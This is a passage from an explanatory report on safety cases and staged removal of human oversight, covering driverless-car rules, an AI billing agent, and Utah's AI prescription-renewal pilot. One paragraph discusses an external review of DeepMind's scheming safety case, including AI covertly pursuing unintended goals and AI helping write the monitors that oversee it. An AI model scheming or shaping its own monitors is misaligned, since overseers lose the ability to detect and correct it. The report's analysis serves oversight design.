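Statistical evidence applies to the system that produced it, and developers keep changing their systems. Waymo combines the crashes and miles from all its software and hardware releases because separate groups would be too small to give precise results. The combined record is a reasonable basis for judging the service's overall effect, but it is weaker evidence about the newest release. If the 271 million miles came equally from ten releases, each would have about 27 million, and even for a release with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Waymo therefore tests each release before deployment and uses the crash record as a later check on those tests.

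An update that looks like an improvement can make some results worse. The stronger model in Claude Code's permission check, for example, raised more false alarms. After a major change, the safest assumption is that the count starts again from zero. After a small change, engineers may be able to argue that most of the old evidence still applies, because the affected part is separate from the rest and the new version passes the same tests. They can argue this fairly confidently about a new error message, but not about a new language model.

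A new setting has a similar effect even if the software stays the same. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, so it offers little evidence about freeways or winter roads. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS study, likewise limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it examined. The human benchmark changes too. The American fatality rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that only matched human drivers in 1994 would have been much more dangerous than human drivers in 2013.

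Frequent model updates can prevent a company from ever collecting enough evidence to meet its target. Suppose the company with the billing agent will stop reviewing fixes once it can show, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than one in 1,000 causes an overcharge that its checks miss. It needs 3,000 fixes in a row without such an error, which takes 150 nights at 20 fixes a night. If the company changes the underlying model every 60 nights, it will never have more than 1,200 fixes from one version. Even if none of them causes a missed overcharge, the company can only show that the rate is no more than one in 400.

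The company could keep one version for longer, or test each new version on thousands of past billing problems before using it. It could also make an overcharge less harmful, for example by holding invoices for a day while a separate program compares them with the previous month's. If one error in 400 would then be acceptable, 1,200 fixes without an error would be enough.

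## Writing the safety case and meeting the legal tests

A run of 1,200 billing fixes without a missed overcharge shows that the agent rarely fails. It doesn't show that the rollback script works, or that anyone would notice if the agent got worse next month. A company that wants to stop reviewing fixes needs a safety case that covers these points too. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. New rules for driverless cars require one, while the rules for other AI systems are looser.

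### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Besides claims and evidence, the example includes warrants, which state what a step in the argument depends on, and defeaters, which could undo a claim. Listing defeaters makes the case's writers consider how they might be wrong.

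The main claim has to be narrow enough to test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. "The billing agent is safe" is too vague for any evidence to settle. A better claim is that if the agent merges small fixes to the discount code without a programmer's approval, no more than one fix in 1,000 will lead to wrong invoices reaching customers. Suppose the company also adds the one-day hold on invoices and the automatic comparison with the previous month's. Its case could then look like this:

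| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Domain: the agent can merge only small fixes to the discount code | Permissions that block other merges, and testers' failed attempts to get around them | The discount code also controls refunds |
| Work: at most 2% of its fixes are faulty | A random sample of past fixes that experts have checked | A new model version |
| Detection: tests stop 80% of faulty fixes, and the invoice comparison flags 75% of the rest | Planted faults and past incidents | Both checks rely on the same misreading of the discount policy |
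| Fallback: flagged invoices stay on hold, and a script restores the old code | Rehearsals at night with nobody on duty | The agent can edit the script |
| Monitoring in use: the company will notice within a month if the agent or its checks get worse | Trials in which testers weaken a check on purpose | Nobody has the job of reading complaints |

The numbers have to support the main claim. If 2 percent of fixes are faulty and the tests miss a fifth of those, 0.4 percent of fixes put a fault into the live code. The invoice comparison misses a quarter of these, which leaves 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000. The warrant for this last step is that the company measured the comparison's 75 percent catch rate on faults that the tests had already missed. If both checks tend to miss the same faults, a rate measured on ordinary faults would be too high.

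One step may also have much less evidence behind it than the others. Suppose the company planted 100 faults, the tests caught 80, and the comparison caught 15 of the remaining 20. The 95 percent confidence interval for 15 out of 20 is 53 to 89 percent. If the comparison's true catch rate were 53 percent, about one fix in 530 would cause wrong invoices, so the company would have to plant more faults or settle for a weaker claim.

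A safety case can fail because one part is missing. Suppose the billing system sends every invoice after 24 hours unless somebody cancels it. The programmer who approved fixes used to cancel the flagged ones, but nobody had written this down. Once the company removes the programmer, the comparison still flags bad invoices, but nobody cancels them, so they go out. One fix in 250 now causes wrong invoices, four times the limit. The evidence about the domain, the work and detection is as good as before, but it can't make up for the missing fallback.

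Reviewers found a similar gap in Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind assumed that people would oversee AI systems inside the company at least as closely and effectively as they oversee human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case, which is a deliberate argument against the original. According to the counter-case, DeepMind asserted this standard of oversight without demonstrating it, and did not specify the deployment's tasks, autonomy level, tools or scale. Oversight of human employees also fails, as in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed millions of computers.

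This objection seems right, even though a counter-case is one-sided by design. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, so nobody should assume that human oversight works without measuring it. Another objection in the counter-case is that the safety argument can become circular when AI systems help write the monitors that later oversee them. If the billing agent wrote the invoice comparison, for example, the company could not treat the two as independent.

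A company can write a safety case before it has the evidence. RobotCorp's managers want one to help them decide whether to fund more work, so it argues only that the company could make a case for deployment once it has built and tested the controls. A first draft is useful at this stage because its gaps show what the company still needs to build or measure.

### The UN rules on automated driving

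On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, which have the same technical requirements. They cover automated driving at SAE Level 3, where the system takes over monitoring the road, and above.

The two regulations differ in legal force. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that Regulation 185 is binding in places that approve cars before sale, such as the European Union and Japan, and a car approved in one of them can be sold in the others. Regulation 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which must each decide whether to write it into law.

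Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect after that period, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

Both regulations require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, a stricter benchmark than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. But the rules don't express this benchmark as a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements.

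Manufacturers therefore have to explain what they take a competent and careful driver to be. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed official guidance that would let them use one or more approaches, with none ranked above the others. The proposal's examples include comparing the car with a reference driver and judging its behaviour directly. Since nobody publishes the mileage of sober, attentive drivers, judging behaviour may be the more practical choice. With this flexibility, two manufacturers could meet different standards, and regulators will need enough expertise to recognise a lenient one.

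The manufacturer must submit a safety case, which officials or their appointed assessors review. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they are expected to audit whether the test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Regulators can also judge whether a simulation is realistic enough to count as evidence, which matters because simulating a billion miles is far easier than driving them.

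The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from development through use on the road. Internal and external auditors examine it periodically. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the draft guidance, auditors would check who is responsible for safety and whether the people making safety decisions have suitable qualifications and experience. A regulator who approves a car sees one version of its software, so auditors are partly judging whether the company can be trusted with later versions.

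Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues note that reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the approved domain. Reports of driving outside the domain are useful because a car that fails to detect that it has left its domain has faulty self-monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. Each car must also store safety-relevant data so that regulators have records they can rely on.

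The rules also assume that a car will not change its driving in real time by learning on the road. Sandhu and colleagues describe this as a prohibition on self-modifying AI. Manufacturers can still change the software through controlled updates. Without this limit, each car could soon run a version nobody had tested, and the evidence in the safety case would no longer apply to it. A coding agent raises a similar problem if it saves notes from past sessions and follows them later, because its behaviour can change while the model stays the same. Its safety case should therefore cover what the agent may remember.

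J3016 leaves an automatic stop optional at Level 3, but the UN rules require safe fallback manoeuvres. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, would clarify that a feature must aim to stop the car in a safe place after leaving its domain, whether or not the feature relies on a user as a fallback.

Regulators are already considering additions. In October, the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These failures differ from an ordinary recall because one bad update can put the same fault into thousands of cars overnight. The international motoring federation FIA's statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

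### California's phases and permits

The United States has no federal system for certifying driverless cars, and *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes the states as their main regulators in practice. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying to deploy its vehicles commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

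Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. A robotaxi therefore needs 100,000 miles of testing before deployment, and a heavy lorry needs a million, 200,000 of them in California. For light vehicles, that distance is only enough to detect a car much more dangerous than a human driver, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

That safety case must cover at least 14 areas specified by the DMV, which will evaluate it and may bring in outside experts. According to the law firm Covington, manufacturers previously had only a voluntary federal self-assessment, in which they tended to describe their products in general terms. Covington also notes that the DMV must find that a vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" before allowing deployment, but that the rules don't define the term. This gives the DMV a lot of discretion, so a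 manufacturer can't know in advance exactly how much evidence will be enough.

A permit covers particular conditions. Manufacturers must have it modified for any of seven kinds of change, including a different automation level or different days of operation, and each modification brings further mileage, safety-case and paperwork requirements. This fits the principle that evidence from one setting may not apply in another. The requirements could also discourage small improvements, or encourage manufacturers to ask for a wide domain at the outset to avoid applying again.

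Other organisations could also list in advance the changes that would reopen a decision. For the billing agent, the list might include a new model, access to another part of the code, and any change to the rollback script. Having the list prevents arguments about whether a change is "minor" when the people who want to make it have a deadline to meet.

### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to making the move from supervision to self-monitoring a legal test. A car passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intended a feature to let it travel autonomously and the feature lets it do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

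A Level 2 car therefore fails the test however well it drives, while a Level 3 car can pass. To pass, a car must also be able to drive safely without supervision, which its J3016 level does not establish. The Act requires government safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

The Act also makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually expected to be the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for ensuring that each authorised car continues to pass the test. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, so responsibility shifts along with the task of monitoring the road.

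Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape Britain's technical requirements, while the Act governs authorisation, operators' licences and cars in use. The government still has to set out much of the detail on these points in secondary legislation.

### Rules for other AI systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight only has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so they don't have to approve every action.

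Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. A company could give a reviewer training, authority and a stop button, and the reviewer might still miss 86 percent of dangerous actions. A regulator could reasonably argue that such oversight isn't effective, but the company could reply that it had provided everything on the list. Measuring how many planted errors the reviewer catches would help settle the dispute.

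The duty applies only to systems that the Act treats as high-risk. These include many used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, along with AI in some regulated products. An agent that fixes discount code would probably fall outside these groups, but the prescription system could fall within them as medical software. Driverless cars come mainly under the EU's vehicle-approval law instead.

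Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to its system.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, for instance by restricting its tools, keep people meaningfully accountable for what it does, apply technical controls, and help end users use the agent responsibly. It also recommends that people approve actions at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible one, and that the organisation check whether that oversight still works.

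*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a separate document, explains how such approvals might be relaxed. Developers would reduce the number of approvals an agent needs only when data on its performance supported doing so. When one agent delegates work to others, whoever runs the system that coordinates them would be responsible for keeping oversight consistent along the chain. Otherwise, an organisation might carefully supervise its own agent while that agent hands the risky part of a job to one that nobody supervises.

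Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue developers autonomy certificates, each describing how autonomously an agent behaves. Other developers and agents could consult the certificate before working with that agent. For example, a company might refuse to let its purchasing agent deal with an agent that can act without approval.

Such a certificate describes how an agent involves its user but doesn't measure how well the agent catches errors. It may not guarantee that a person is involved, because Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI. An agent certified at level 4, where the user is an approver, could get all its approvals from a second agent that tends to miss the same errors. A useful certificate would therefore state whether the approver is human and give the measured miss rate of whatever checks the agent's work.

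### What each set of rules requires

The rules and proposals differ in what they rely on to keep a system safe:

| | A person | A result | A process | A responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulations | Only where the design relies on a user to take over | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Safety case, audited safety management, reporting | Manufacturer |
| California | Safety driver in the first phase | No unreasonable risk | Phases, minimum mileage, safety case, permits | Manufacturer |
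| UK Act | A user ready to take over in some cars | Safe and legal driving without monitoring | Authorisation and regulation in use | Authorised self-driving entity |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Someone able to understand, override and stop the system | No set error rate | Design for oversight | Developer, with separate duties for the organisation using the system |
| Singapore framework | Approval at significant checkpoints | No set error rate | Risk limits, technical controls, checks on oversight | The organisations and people involved |
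| Autonomy certificates | Depends on the level, and may be an AI | None | Outside certification | Developer |

Regulators can easily check whether a system has a human supervisor, but requiring one can leave a weak supervisor in place. Requiring a safety result is closer to what the public cares about, but nobody can measure that result for rare accidents before deployment. The driving rules therefore require both a result and a process, so that regulators can examine how a manufacturer finds its mistakes before its vehicles have driven enough miles to count them.

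The difference matters most to a company that wants to remove the human supervisor. Under the UN and British rules, it can do so if the car is safe enough without one. But under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, even if its automatic checks catch far more errors in tests than people do. The company could stop having people approve each action, but it would still need them to monitor the system and stop it when necessary.

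The billing agent probably falls under none of these rules, so its owner has to decide what counts as safe enough and who may judge the case. The team that built the agent shouldn't judge its own case. It would be better for someone outside the team to write a counter-case, and for a manager who will answer for any wrong invoices to have the power to refuse approval.

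## Handing over in stages

After a manager approves a safety case, the company can remove human checks one at a time and use what it learns at each stage to decide whether to go on.

### The usual order

In the first stage, which engineers often call shadow mode, the system does the same work as people but its output isn't used. The billing agent writes a fix for every bug that the programmers fix, but nobody merges its version. Comparing the two fixes shows how often the agent would have been wrong, at no risk to customers. Somebody still has to judge the differences, because the programmer's fix may be the faulty one.

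In the second stage, a person approves each action before it takes effect. The company learns which fixes reviewers reject, and it can plant errors to find out how many they miss. But it still doesn't know how quickly it would notice and repair a fault in live code, because reviewers catch many faults first.

Review afterwards provides that information. The agent merges a fix, and a programmer reads it within a day. Errors reach customers for the first time at this stage, so the company should already have rehearsed its rollback and made sure it can tolerate a day's worth of errors.

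In the next stage, sampled review, programmers read perhaps 5 or 10 percent of fixes, chosen at random. This shows whether the error rate stays the same over months of ordinary work.

In the last stage, people see only the cases that the agent escalates. Before starting this stage, the company should check its samples for errors in cases the agent did not escalate. It is sensible to keep reviewing a small random sample during this stage, to find mistakes the agent made with confidence.

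| Stage | What the company learns for the first time | What should open the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | How often the system would be wrong | An error rate low enough that reviewers can keep up |
| Approval before each action | What reviewers reject and what they miss | Few rejections over a number of cases fixed in advance, a measured catch rate, and a tested way to undo errors |
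| Review afterwards | How long errors last and what it takes to undo them | An error rate below the limit, with every error undone before serious harm |
| Sampled review | Whether the error rate holds over time | Very few errors among cases the system did not escalate |
| Escalations only | Whether people can still handle hard cases when they no longer see easy ones | Nothing further; the random sample continues |

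### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah has written a similar sequence into a contract with Doctronic, a health technology company. In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part legally in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic during the trial of its system.

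A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system looks up the prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalate the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It sets out three phases:

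1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out first, and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

The first threshold has since changed. The signed agreement defines it by number of patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total. Under the new threshold, each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval.

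This is a considerable improvement. The formulary, the list of drugs the system may renew, has about 190 entries, so 250 prescriptions spread evenly would average little more than one per drug. The agreement sorts those drugs into at least nine classes. If the new groups match these classes, doctors will review more than 2,000 prescriptions before the last group moves on, including 250 for blood thinners.

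Utah has not published any stage in which the system runs silently. Before the pilot launched, the main evidence was a study by Doctronic's own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's diagnosis matched the doctor's about 80 percent of the time. The pilot covers prescription renewals, which the study did not test. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues in Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that Utah should have demanded data on refills first. Running the system silently beside doctors who were already renewing prescriptions would have produced that data.

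### The first results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI escalated the remaining 28 percent of cases, and doctors thought 31 percent of those escalations were too cautious.

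At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and the first doctor would hold up about 65 of them. In phase two, the pharmacy would receive those 65 before any doctor had seen them. Most of those 65 renewals are probably harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. It also reports that Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk".

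Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They may have been fair, but their employer wanted the pilot to advance. They also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not have known to ask either. The state has since started an independent review.

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This figure overstates the system's performance because nobody rechecked the first doctor's approvals. If the first doctor and the AI both overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, the case counted as a success.

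The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the renewals are safe. Planting errors would show how many unsafe renewals the doctors catch, but the benchmarks in the agreement don't include such a test.

The agreement also sets no pass mark for the benchmarks it includes. For a later pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. At Doctronic's rate, there would be about 22 disagreements in the first group.

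If doctors agree with each other only about 91 percent of the time, even an excellent system can't count on reaching the 98 percent pass mark, and the company's reviewers may feel pressure to approve doubtful cases. Utah's pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI may diagnose acne and prescribe creams for it, handles this better by treating dangerous mistakes more strictly than ordinary disagreements. Two independent doctors review every prescription in advance. To move to the next stage, the AI needs at least 95 percent agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that require it to block the request or hand it over.

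### The objections and the current phase

In April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after the launch. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that a patient's condition has often changed after six months, and that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

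The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still checking every refill. The doctor's check is a good defence of phase one, but once a group of drugs enters phase two, that defence will no longer apply to it, and the state will need to answer the board's objection with results.

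Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, objected that nobody had planned an independent evaluation and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She also warned that patients who skip a visit to renew a prescription lose a chance of preventive care. Reviewing renewals can't detect this harm, because each renewal may be correct while nobody notices the patient's rising blood pressure. The agreement reduces the risk by limiting how many refills a patient may get before seeing a clinician.

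The state has answered some of these objections. Besides the independent review, it has set up a working group with the medical board and clarified liability. It has also removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the formulary.

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, although the agreement first requires a doctor to review every decision for another 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare instead describes phase two as a review of a 10 percent sample of decisions, which would be a much weaker check. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state must decide on any extension.

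Doctronic may also change the system before it advances. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found so many escalations overcautious. This would save patients time, but the system may also approve more renewals that doctors would have held back. The 91 percent figure comes from the more cautious version, so before the new version enters phase two, doctors should review its renewals in advance.

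Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that Utah is extending the approach with three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

### Letting AI direct human attention

A handover can also keep a person on every case and let AI decide which cases get more attention. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of this approach in breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the other, AI rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

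Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, so the share missed was about a quarter lower with AI. Those using AI raised no more false alarms, and interim results had shown that their reading workload was 44 percent lower.

Finding more cancers at screening does not always help patients, since some would never have harmed them. The rate of cancers that appear between screenings is a better measure, because these include dangerous ones that the radiologists missed. This rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's evidence that the new arrangement is better is therefore weaker than its evidence that the arrangement is no worse.

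The AI took over deciding which scans needed a second radiologist, but it never dismissed a scan by itself. If it rated a scan with cancer as low risk, one radiologist could still catch the cancer. A hospital can't use this result to justify removing that radiologist, because the trial tested radiologists and AI together.

This trial also randomly assigned some patients to usual care, which the Utah pilot does not do. Utah can count how often doctors disagree with the AI, but without a comparison group it can't easily tell whether patients end up healthier or sicker than they would have been with usual care.

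### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, started with a monitor in each car, an employee who could intervene. The company removed the monitors gradually between January and August 2026, beginning with a few cars.

Running cars with and without monitors at the same time is a sensible way to start, because it exposes few passengers to an unexpected fault and lets the company compare the two groups on the same streets. But Tesla published little evidence from the change. To judge it, outsiders would need to know each group's miles and crashes, how often monitors stepped in to prevent a crash, and how much help remote operators gave.

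A gradual change can also happen without a clear moment of decision. If a company raises the share of cars without monitors by a few percentage points at a time, no single step seems important enough to require a safety case. California's rules prevent this by making driverless testing a separate phase with its own mileage requirement. A company elsewhere could set its own stages by publishing in advance the results it needs before it removes monitors from, say, 10, 50 and 100 percent of its cars.

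### How many errors a sample finds

The number of errors that sampled review brings to light each week is

errors found = decisions × error rate × share sampled × reviewers' catch rate

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week and 1 percent are wrong. Reviewers read 5 percent of the decisions and catch half the errors they see:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25

One error therefore surfaces about every four weeks, out of about 40 that the system makes in that time. The chance that none surfaces in four weeks is 37 percent, so a manager learns very little from an empty report.

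Focusing reviews on risky decisions can catch more errors than doubling the sample, which would double both the errors found and the work. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 decisions are of a risky type and contain 8 of the 10 errors. If reviewers spend 40 of their 50 weekly reviews on that type, they will see an average of 3.2 errors and catch 1.6, more than six times as many as before. The other 10 reviews should be drawn at random from the remaining decisions, in case the company is wrong about which type is risky. To estimate the overall error rate, the company has to calculate each group's rate separately and weight it by the group's size. Otherwise, the extra reviews of risky decisions will make the system look much worse than it is.

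### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to keep reviewing one kind of action depends partly on cost. A review pays for itself in prevented errors if

cost of a review < error rate × added catch rate × loss per error

The added catch rate is the share of all errors that only the reviewer would stop. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, it was 13.6 percent without an automatic check but only 0.57 percent with one. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and causes an average loss of €10,000. Without the check, each prompt prevents an average loss of

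0.001 × 0.136 × €10,000 = €1.36

If a programmer costs €60 an hour and takes five seconds to answer, the prompt costs about 8 cents. Without the automatic check, the prompt is well worth that cost. Adding the check reduces the prompt's benefit to about 6 cents, which is less than it costs, even though the programmer and the commands are the same.

The error rate in this formula should be a cautious estimate. Suppose reviewing a billing fix takes 15 minutes and costs €15, a missed fault costs €3,000, and the reviewer would catch half of the faults that get past the tests. After 250 fixes without such a fault, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the fault rate. A review could then be worth up to 0.012 × 0.5 × €3,000 = €18, which is more than it costs, so the company should keep reviewing every fix. After 1,000 fixes without a fault, the bound is 0.3 percent and a review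 is worth at most €4.50, so the company can reasonably stop reviewing every fix.

This calculation omits the evidence that reviews provide about the system, which can make a sample worth keeping even when the errors it catches no longer justify the effort of reviewing. The calculation also relies on an average, which is a poor guide to a loss from which the organisation or a patient could not recover.

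### Rules for promotion

An organisation should promote types of action, not whole systems. Utah now does this with its drug groups, where a good record with hay fever tablets no longer helps blood thinners to advance. For each type, the furthest suitable stage depends on how easily people can undo an error and how easily they can check the result. For the billing agent, the limits might look like this:

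| Type of action | Example | Furthest stage | Permission expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, easy to check | Correcting the wording on an invoice template | Escalations only, plus a small random sample | 6 months |
| Easy to undo, hard to check | Changing a discount rule while invoices are on hold | Sampled review by experts | 3 months |
| Hard to undo, easy to check | Deleting files that a backup should contain | Sampled review, if an automatic check confirms the backup before each deletion | 3 months |
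| Hard to undo, hard to check | Converting the live customer database | Approval before each action | 1 month |

The third row depends on the automatic check running before the action, because if a deletion is reviewed only afterwards, the company can only find out what it has lost. In the last row, the agent has permission only to propose the action, but even that permission should expire, because reviewers may gradually stop reading the proposals.

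The organisation should fix the number of cases and the pass mark before each stage begins, and the system should move up one stage at a time. If it misses the pass mark, it should stay where it is, even if the project is behind schedule. Utah's policy office says in its FAQ that pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". The pass mark should count dangerous misses separately, as it does in the acne pilot. It also shouldn't reward escalating less, or developers will be tempted to make the system overconfident.

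A permission with no expiry date continues until somebody finds a reason to withdraw it, even if the model, the customers and the code have all changed since it was granted. If the permission has an expiry date, somebody has to present recent evidence to keep it. Utah's agreements last for at most 12 months, and the company has to ask for an extension. If the manager who renews the billing agent's permissions is on holiday when one expires, the agent goes back to the previous stage until the manager returns.

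## Watching the system afterwards and stepping back down

A system can get worse long before its permission expires. Once nobody approves each action, its owner also has fewer ways of finding out.

### Fewer corrections and later errors

A reviewer who sends back a faulty fix prevents an error and shows the developers what the agent gets wrong. Reviewing only a sample of fixes produces far fewer of these corrections, and escalations show only the cases the agent was unsure about.

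Errors also surface later. A programmer who approved each fix could catch a wrong discount before the merge. Without that review, the first sign may be a customer's complaint a month later. By then, other fixes may depend on the faulty code and hundreds of invoices may need correcting.

People also get out of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres used it on some days and switched it off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before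 its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as you would expect if those rates were partly due to luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly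 changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. That difference could easily be chance, although the confidence interval also includes a fall to about 23 percent.

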